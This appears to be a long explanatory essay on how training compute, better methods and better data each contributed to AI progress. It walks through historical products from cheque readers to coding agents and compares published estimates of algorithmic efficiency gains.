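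Savings are similar for real agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a set of programming tasks in which providers could reuse the cache for more than 95% of the text. Providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for reused text, but it still becomes a large part of the bill for long software tasks, and the cache occupies memory that could serve other users. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent tasks grew rapidly after November 2025 and now make up most of the work of production inference systems.

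Customers have also used falling prices to buy better models. Zhu finds that the average list price of available models rose by about 7% a year, even as the price of a given ability fell, because each new model launched at a price close to that of the models it surpassed. More people are also using AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although part of that pays for training and experiments.

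Gundlach and colleagues warn that if this continues, only people and organisations with large budgets may be able to afford the best models. Less demanding users may not have to wait long for similar performance. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

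## Where AI became useful, and what compute had to do with it

Cheap answers matter only if they are good enough to use. To see what compute contributed, we can compare several products by how old the method was, how much compute the useful version took to train, how the error rate changed, and when people began to rely on the product.

| Product | Method first shown | Training compute | Change in quality | Wide use |
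|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque readers | 1989 | About 2 × 10¹² FLOP | Cheques left for clerks fell from 31% to 17% | 1996 |
| Speech recognition | Late 1980s | About 10¹⁸ FLOP | Wrong words fell from 16.0% to 12.3% | 2012 |
| Neural translation | 1997 to 2014 | About 7 × 10²¹ FLOP | Closed about 60% of the gap to human translators | 2016 |
| Chatbots | 2017 | Over 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Made-up statements fell from 41% to 21% | 2022 |
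| Coding agents | 2017 | 10²⁵ FLOP or more | Software problems solved rose from 2% to about 80% | 2025 |

Compute grew more than a trillionfold from the first row to the last, but each product also does a much broader job than the one above it.

### Cheque reading in the 1990s

Neural networks were earning money long before AlexNet. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits, and from 1996 American banks used its descendants to read the amounts on cheques. LeNet-5, the best-known version, did 341,000 multiply-adds per digit and trained on 60,000 pictures, which it went through 20 times:

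3 × 2 × 341,000 × 60,000 × 20 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP

That is less than a hundred-thousandth of AlexNet's training compute. It took two or three days on a single processor.

This small amount of compute was enough because the banks didn't need the machine to read every cheque. According to the 1998 paper by LeCun and colleagues, the banks considered a reader worth buying if it handled half of the cheques with no more than 1% wrong and left the rest for clerks. In a test on business cheques, the new system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. An earlier system with the same error rate had rejected 31%.

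A neural network could therefore be useful without GPUs. But the cheque reader had to recognise only a few kinds of symbol, and it could pass difficult cases to a person.

### Speech recognition

Speech is much harder because every speaker sounds different and the vocabulary is large. Until 2012, most recognisers used Gaussian mixture models, a statistical method, to judge which speech sound each short slice of audio contained. *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015) describes this method as a 30-year-old industry standard. Researchers had tried neural networks in the late 1980s, but a "20-year dry-spell" followed (Vanhoucke, *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, 2012). The early networks usually had only one layer between input and output, and they didn't improve on the standard method enough to replace it.

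Google's 2012 network shows how much compute a useful version took. It looked at 11 neighbouring slices of sound, each described by 40 numbers, and passed them through four layers of 2,560 units to choose among 7,969 possible speech states. That makes about 41 million weights. The training data came to about 5,780 hours, or 2.1 billion slices at 100 per second. Each weight acts once per slice, so the 6ND rule works here even though it failed for AlexNet:

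6 × 41 million × 2.1 billion ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per pass

Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) report in *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that one training pass took 321 hours on one GPU. A pass required about as much computation as AlexNet's whole training run, which implies a GPU utilisation of 43%. Their descriptions of the training schedule suggest one to six passes, so the total was probably between 6 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A workstation from 1990, at roughly 10 million FLOP/s, would have needed about 1,600 years for a single pass.

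*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) collected results from Microsoft, Google, IBM and the University of Toronto. The table gives the share of words each method got wrong.

| Task | Hours of speech used to train the network | Older method | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |
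| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The network also made better use of data. On telephone conversations, the older method needed 2,000 hours of speech and a combination of several systems to get its error rate down to 18.6%.

Some of the improvement had little to do with the amount of compute. On the same telephone test, a network with one wide layer got 25.7% of words wrong, while one with seven narrower layers got 19.6% wrong. Both had 45.1 million parameters, so they needed about the same compute for each slice of sound. Finer labels also helped: when Microsoft researchers trained a network to distinguish speech sounds by the sounds on either side of them, the share of voice searches it got completely right rose from 59.3% to 68.1%. Dong Yu, who contributed this idea in 2010, was too excited to sleep the night he saw the results, according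 to Microsoft's *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search*.

Researchers initially gave much of the credit to pretraining, in which each layer first learns patterns in the sound without labels. Pretraining turned out to help mainly by giving the weights sensible starting values, and simpler methods could do that when there was plenty of labelled speech. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury explain in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that training was so slow, even on GPUs, that nobody could run enough experiments to find out which parts of the method mattered. Faster chips therefore made larger networks possible and also let researchers test their ideas.

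More compute soon allowed deeper networks. In *On Rectified Linear Units for Speech Processing*, Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues trained networks on several hundred machines at Google. The word error rate fell from 16.0% with one layer to 11.4% with four and 10.9% with eight, but networks with ten and twelve layers did slightly worse than the one with eight. They also replaced the units' smooth response curve with a rule that turns negative totals into zero, which lowered the four-layer network's error rate from 11.8% to 11.4% and made training faster.

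The recogniser also had to keep up with the speaker. A straightforward program took 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech on an ordinary processor. Storing the weights in 8 bits and using faster instructions cut that to 0.21 seconds without losing accuracy.

*Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012) reported that Microsoft announced a product with a deep network in June 2012. Google's followed that summer in a new version of Android. People were already searching by voice, so the network improved an existing product, and we can't date its usefulness to a single moment. The advance helped some products more than others. If errors are independent and 12.3% of words are wrong, a three-word search is transcribed perfectly about two times in three, and the user can immediately see a mistake and try again. At YouTube's error rate of 47.6%, only one three-word phrase in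 seven would be right.

### Machine translation

Google Translate also had more than 500 million users by early 2016, before it used neural networks. It translated phrase by phrase, using statistics from existing translations. That September, Google began replacing this system with a neural network, starting with Chinese to English.

The network read a whole sentence before translating it. Its main component, a recurrent network that can retain information over many words, dated from 1997. The other important part was attention, which researchers had introduced for translation only two years earlier. It lets the network refer back to the relevant source words as it writes each new one. Google's engineers also split rare words into pieces so the system could handle names and other words it hadn't seen in training.

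Google trained a research version of its English-to-French translation system on 96 Nvidia K80 graphics cards for about nine days, including a final stage of reinforcement learning. If the cards ran at a third of their peak speed, this took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The production system had 100 to 1,000 times as much text per language pair, and OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training it took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, several thousand times as much as Google's speech network.

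Google announced that the new system reduced translation errors by 60% on average, based on raters' scores from 0 to 6 rather than a count of errors. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system closed 60% of the gap to humans. The test used isolated sentences from news stories and Wikipedia, and a high average score doesn't mean that a translated contract or medical leaflet is safe to use without checking.

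The network probably needed the extra compute, because it had to learn from far more text than earlier neural translators could process. But it also relied on attention, a recent technique, so faster chips alone don't explain the advance. Google also needed to run the system affordably for hundreds of millions of people, and its first TPU, already in its data centres, helped it do so.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

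Language models had no such obvious product at first. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs, but they often wandered or contradicted themselves. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 70 times as much compute to train and could translate, summarise or answer questions when given a few examples in its prompt. Both were transformers, a design from 2017, trained to predict the next token.

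A model trained to predict text doesn't necessarily follow instructions. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model replied with similar requests, such as to explain gravity to a six-year-old, because a list of exercises was a plausible continuation of the text.

OpenAI dealt with this by training on human feedback. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second model would rank higher. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that the imitation and reinforcement learning stages for the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself.

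Training with human feedback made a large difference to users. Contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the model should use only the information in the prompt, the share of answers with made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. The contractors' preference doesn't show that the smaller model was more accurate overall, and it didn't know more than GPT-3. The feedback mostly taught models to use abilities they had acquired in the first stage of training, which used much more compute.

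OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website, and a million people signed up within five days. It was based on a model that had finished its main training early that year, and programmers could already pay to use similar models. ChatGPT differed from those in its training for conversation, its simple interface and its price. OpenAI's researchers counted 700 million weekly users by July 2025, equal to about a tenth of the world's adults.

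ChatGPT is therefore good evidence that compute was necessary but not enough. A model the size of GPT-2 would have made a poor assistant even with the same feedback, but GPT-3 had existed for more than two years before the public took much interest.

### Why usefulness can arrive suddenly

Loss and error rates usually improve gradually, but the decision to use a tool is closer to yes or no. As with the 50-step jobs discussed earlier, small gains in the reliability of each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. If the steps are independent, a 20-step task succeeds 36% of the time when each step is 95% reliable (0.95²⁰) and 90% of the time when each is 99.5% reliable.

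Whether that is good enough depends on what it costs to find and fix mistakes. Suppose the task takes a person 60 minutes. Checking the AI's attempt takes 30 minutes, and if the attempt is wrong, the person does the whole task by hand. The average time in minutes is then

30 + 60 × (1 − p²⁰)

where p is the reliability per step.

| Reliability per step | Whole task succeeds | Average time with AI |
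|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 68 minutes |
| 97% | 54% | 57 minutes |
| 98% | 67% | 50 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 41 minutes |
| 99.5% | 90% | 36 minutes |

The AI starts to save time at about 96.6% reliability per step. Below that, a sensible person won't use it, however fast it is improving. If many people have similar work, they will start using it at about the same time, and the technology will seem to have arrived suddenly.

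Real steps aren't independent, and a system that detects its own mistakes can do much better than this formula predicts. But the formula explains why the same error rate can be fine for one product and too high for another. Users can check a voice search in a second, but a translation into a language they can't read is very hard to check. A traveller may still be happy with the general meaning.

### Driverless cars

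A driverless car's mistake can kill someone before anyone has time to correct it. In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon University car called Navlab 5 steered itself for 98% of a 2,850-mile trip across the United States, while the researchers controlled the speed. Google started its driverless car project, now called Waymo, in 2009, and AlexNet greatly improved computer vision in 2012. But Waymo didn't open a service without human drivers to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

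The delay was partly because it is hard to predict what other road users will do and to handle rare events, such as a police officer directing traffic. Waymo also needed detailed maps, laser sensors, staff to help stranded cars and permission from regulators. More compute helps with some of this, for example by making it possible to simulate more journeys, but it can't replace evidence from real roads.

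The amount of evidence needed is huge because people drive fairly safely. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, by the figure that the research organisation RAND used in 2016. If a driverless car had exactly that death rate, r, its chance of completing m miles without a death would be e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, we need enough miles without a death to bring that chance down to 5%:

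m = ln 20 / r ≈ 275 million miles

RAND calculated that a fleet of 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Less serious crashes happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner, but after a major software change it is unclear how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Coding agents

Programming is at the other extreme, because a computer can check much of the work. An agent can change code, run the program's tests, read the error messages and try again before a person sees the result. In the example above, if checking takes 5 minutes instead of 30, the AI starts saving time at 88% reliability per step.

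Tools that suggested the next few lines of code were already popular by 2022, but AI could rarely complete whole programming tasks. SWE-bench, a test from October 2023, gives a model a real bug report or feature request and checks whether its changes to the software pass the project's tests. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 2% of the problems. By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 81% of 500 SWE-bench problems that programmers had checked for fairness. These are somewhat easier than the full set, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

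The transformer was not new by then, and the best models took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, dozens of times as much as GPT-3. Developers also trained them with reinforcement learning on programming problems.

The software around the model also mattered. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University built SWE-agent, which gives a model convenient commands for searching and editing files. With it, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 1.3% when the model received some relevant files and had to write its answer in a single response. The gain required no further training, but each attempt cost about 12 times as much because the agent used far more tokens. The improvement therefore came from both a better method and more inference compute, and neither would have helped much without the other.

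Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025. Quilici and colleagues observed rapid growth in long agent tasks after November 2025, which suggests that many programmers began to rely on agents around then.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In its first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to the models. A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and its horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results crosses 50%. The horizon does not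 measure how long the model itself takes.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) got the same result after adding newer tasks and re-testing the later models. The trend starts with GPT-2 and continues smoothly through GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with no jump when the public suddenly became interested in ChatGPT. By early 2026, models could complete nearly all of the original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less.

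*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

A 27-hour horizon at 50% success is less impressive if a job requires reliability. If a model is equally likely to go wrong at any point in a task, its success rate halves with every additional 27 hours. It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 8.7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 23 minutes. METR doesn't assume this pattern, and real failures may follow a different one, but any reasonable curve gives a much shorter horizon at 99% than at 50%.

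According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who were timed had about five years of relevant experience on average but little or no prior knowledge of the particular task. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project might need much less time. The tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as unrealistic and objects to people treating the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace many office workers.

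The November update partly addresses this by including open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour figure doesn't apply to those tasks.

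### What people use AI for now

Test results don't measure whether people benefit from AI. Scientists are a useful group to study because their work ranges from routine programming to open-ended judgement. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists use AI every day, and on average they say it saves them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spend on more research.

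The scientists estimated those seven hours themselves, with no comparison group, and most of the researchers behind the study work for Google. People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In an early 2025 experiment, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is a good reason not to take the seven hours literally.

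Estimates of how many scientists use AI also vary. In a survey that the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) published a year earlier, 25.9% of researchers used AI tools at least daily. Use has probably grown since then, but the two surveys also sampled different groups.

Records of actual use don't rely on people's memories. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages about science. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of requests. They had all signed up for the plan, so they may be keener on AI than their colleagues. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions, but again only with the company's own product.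 Such records show that people find AI worth returning to, but they don't measure how much more science those people produce.

AI companies may gain the most, since much of their work is programming. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Newsroom America reports that METR concluded the speed of AI progress there may have doubled. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

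Faster work at one stage can also cause delays at the next. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Demand for ways to check AI's output was also strong. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) notes that AI helps less in the laboratory, where researchers still have to do experiments and wait for results.

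## How much of the progress came from compute rather than methods and data

Translators, chatbots and coding agents all became useful after developers had both more compute and better methods, so their success can't show which mattered more. Researchers compare the two by estimating how much extra compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the better method.

### Effective compute

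A graph can show ability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, with each step to the right meaning ten times as much compute. Models of different sizes that share the same methods form a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, because a model needs less compute to reach the same ability. The size of this shift is the efficiency gain.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an early example from image recognition. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of its training compute, or about 10¹⁶ FLOP. A network trained with the 2019 methods and as much compute as AlexNet should therefore be as good as one trained with the 2012 methods and 44 times as much compute. Its effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, is 44 times AlexNet's.

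That last step works only if the old and new lines are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with scale, so no single number describes it.

When better methods let a model reach the same performance with less compute, researchers usually call the gain algorithmic progress, but the term also covers gains from better training data.

### The eight-month estimate

Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that each parameter and token became more effective by a fixed percentage every year. They estimated those percentages by fitting about 90 versions of the formula to the results. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to compute efficiency growing 2.7x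 a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x.

At about this rate, better methods and data would have made training roughly 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of that growth and better methods and data for 42%.

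Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The split depends on which models they compare.

| Comparison | Larger models and more text | Better methods and data |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM network (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
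| Early transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Over all their comparisons, they conclude that scale accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement.

The 22,000x figure is an extrapolation. Nobody has shown that a modern model can match an old one with 1/22,000 of the compute, and Ho and colleagues say their data contain nothing close to it. New methods and larger models also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When the researchers later updated their data, the central estimate stayed at about 3x a year, but the interval widened to between 1.5x and 64x.

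### Whitfill's criticism

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. But some have better methods, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

If the developers with the best methods also train on the most text, their models will be good for both reasons, but the fit will assign the whole advantage to the text and make progress in methods look too slow. The opposite bias can arise when a developer with excellent methods leads the market with a fairly small model and sees no reason to pay for a larger one. The fit will then underestimate the benefit of scale and overestimate the benefit of methods.

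Whitfill simulated both cases with methods that improved 45% a year. The formula gave only 16.5% a year when better methods went with more text (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% a year when they went with less text (a correlation of −0.5).

He suspects that the estimated rate of progress is too high. In controlled experiments with fixed methods, the Chinchilla exponent for data is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04, which makes extra text look far less useful. They calculate the rate of progress by dividing the yearly improvement by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Taken at face value, this correction would mean that the compute needed for a given loss halves every six years instead of every eight months.

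The factor of nine is probably too large. Ho and colleagues left out the loss floor, and a power law without a floor fits the same results with smaller exponents. But leaving it out should shrink the yearly improvement as well as the exponent, so the ratio between them may hardly change. The team reports that adding a floor made no practical difference to the halving time. Whitfill calls his figure a first pass, but his general point applies to almost any estimate that relies on models companies chose to build. Anson Ho, a lead researcher on the 2024 paper, called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 review for Epoch AI.

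### Two changes that pay off at scale

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose both the compute and the methods. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the rule each unit applies to the sum of its inputs or how the model tracks word order. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

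Most changes saved less than half of the compute. The researchers also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, the recurrent design from 1997 that Google used for translation. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, improved efficiency by 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of cutting text into tokens brings the total to about 76x, only 1/290 of the 22,000x.

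The team then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's loss falls faster with compute. The exponent for the loss above the floor is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^1.39 (0.093/0.067 = 1.39). The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's is proportional to C^0.39, so it grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, this ratio rose from 7.9 to 29 as the target loss got lower. At the scale of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, it would be about 77.

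The balance between model size and the amount of training text also matters more as models grow. Following Kaplan and colleagues' advice instead of Hoffmann and colleagues' wastes little compute in a small model but most of it in a very large one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
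|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360x | 100% |

This leaves a factor of 6.5 between their total and the 22,000x. Better data, other innovations or errors in either estimate could explain it.

If these results are right, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of new ideas came from running a few old ideas at larger scale. LSTMs fall further behind transformers every year because developers train larger transformers, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of growing mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs rises 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2x because the researchers assume that mixture-of-experts designs save the same share of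 compute at every size.

Their figures can show how much compute and methods depend on each other. Suppose a developer starts with an LSTM and 10¹⁶ FLOP and ends with modern methods and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| What changes | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Only compute | 1.3 million-fold |
| Only methods | About 20-fold |
| Both | 4.4 billion-fold |

Multiplying the first two rows gives only 26 million. The remaining factor of 168 appears only when the developer has both more compute and better methods. On a logarithmic scale, compute alone accounts for 63% of the growth, methods alone for 14%, and the combination for 23%. A small research group that stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained less from ten years of better methods than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would have given it.

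These figures depend on extrapolating over more than five orders of magnitude, because the largest LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Over that distance, a small error in a curve's slope becomes a large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. A less cautious way of varying it gave a range of 17x to 2.16 million x. In each case, the two main changes still accounted for most of the gain.

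The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap. The final experiments took only three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

Some evidence suggests that scale matters even more than this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. Their estimates are 7x with 10²² FLOP and 20x with 10²⁰ FLOP. The disagreement shows that such multipliers are very uncertain, but both are well above the fixed 2x that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

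### The best models and all the others

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at finished models instead. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

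Here y is the score, adjusted for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which turns the usual S-shaped curve into a straight line. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79, which would raise a score from 30% to 49%. The period term measures progress that all developers shared, and the developer term measures whether a company's models do better than their compute would predict. The remainder is specific to each model.

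Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first and last parts of the sample, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 7.5 (10^(0.69/0.79)). That is about 3.5x a year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

Compute grew much more than that at the frontier. The best model at the start of the sample, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best at the end, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. By the researchers' figures, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute.

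| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between the two companies | +0.3 |
| Differences particular to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

More compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. Mertens and colleagues also calculate that compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's, and they summarise the share for frontier models as 80% to 90%.

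Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. The developer and release period explain about another fifth, and almost half is specific to individual models.

Both results can be true because they cover different ranges of compute. The frontier comparison covers a 5,000-fold difference in compute, far larger than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress or the differences in efficiency between developers, which reach about 61-fold. Most other comparisons are between models much closer in compute, where efficiency can easily decide the outcome. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, so a model can outperform another that used ten times as much compute.

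The way Mertens and colleagues counted compute also lowers its share. Many of the models are variants of the same base model, which someone else adapted with a little extra training. Where a variant had no token count of its own, the researchers used the base model's, so compute can't explain why two such variants score differently.

The frontier result depends heavily on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in its records. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.2, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient. Compute would still be the largest factor, and Mertens and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they leave out the models with the least reliable compute estimates.

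The paper's appendix also suggests that shared progress mattered more for large models. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.47 and shared progress adds 0.80. Shared progress is therefore worth about a 50-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold in the main result. With these figures, the 5,000-fold increase in compute would contribute about twice as much as shared progress, rather than four times as much. But 61 models are too few to settle which result is right.

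*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives some support to the emphasis on compute. On four of six tasks, the best score developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute (the compute used for the main stage of training on text) stayed relatively stable over time.

Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new. They also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they didn't know how much compute those models used to answer the questions. With those models included, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though compute remained the main factor.

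### A higher estimate for methods and data

Anson Ho's 2026 review makes the strongest case for giving methods and data more credit. His best guess is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This is higher than his 2024 estimate, partly because it includes reinforcement learning and other training done after pre-training. Early reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

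If training compute grows 5x a year, the size of this gain determines which factor contributes more.

| Yearly gain from methods and data | Share of growth in effective compute due to actual compute |
|---|---|
| 2x | 70% |
| 3x | 59% |
| 10x | 41% |
| 50x | 29% |

The other estimates in the review don't narrow the range much. Their central values run from 3x to about 20x a year, and their error bars together stretch from 1.1x to 300x. Most researchers fitted a line through a few models that reached about the same score with less and less compute. With so few models, odd pairs can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

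Estimates that agree aren't always independent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, lists three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. But the 6-month figure is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and the 7.5-month figure is based on the falling cost of running models, not the compute needed to train them.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU. Ho calculates that this implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one exam, but it shows that methods and data made a large difference without more compute in the final training run.

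### Better data

A gain of 10x a year seems too large for better algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would use compute about a million times as efficiently. Yet both are transformers, and Ho doubts that the differences in design could account for so much. He thinks much of the gain came from better data. Beren Millidge made this argument earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

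Developers trained early language models on web pages with little filtering. They now choose text far more carefully, use other models to generate large amounts of training material, and pay experts to write examples. Surge AI, one supplier of such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

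With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave an efficiency gain of 12.0x and the newer model recipes gave 3.7x. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the progress. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, but their results suggest some overlap. The separate gains multiply to 44x, whereas changing both at once gave about 15x over the six years (1.57x a year).

That rate is half of Ho and colleagues' 3x a year. The experiment's small scale may explain part of the difference, since it would miss most of any gain that grows with compute. The rate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Patel and Han expect that different data would do better on tests of programming or problem-solving, and that the numbers would be very different.

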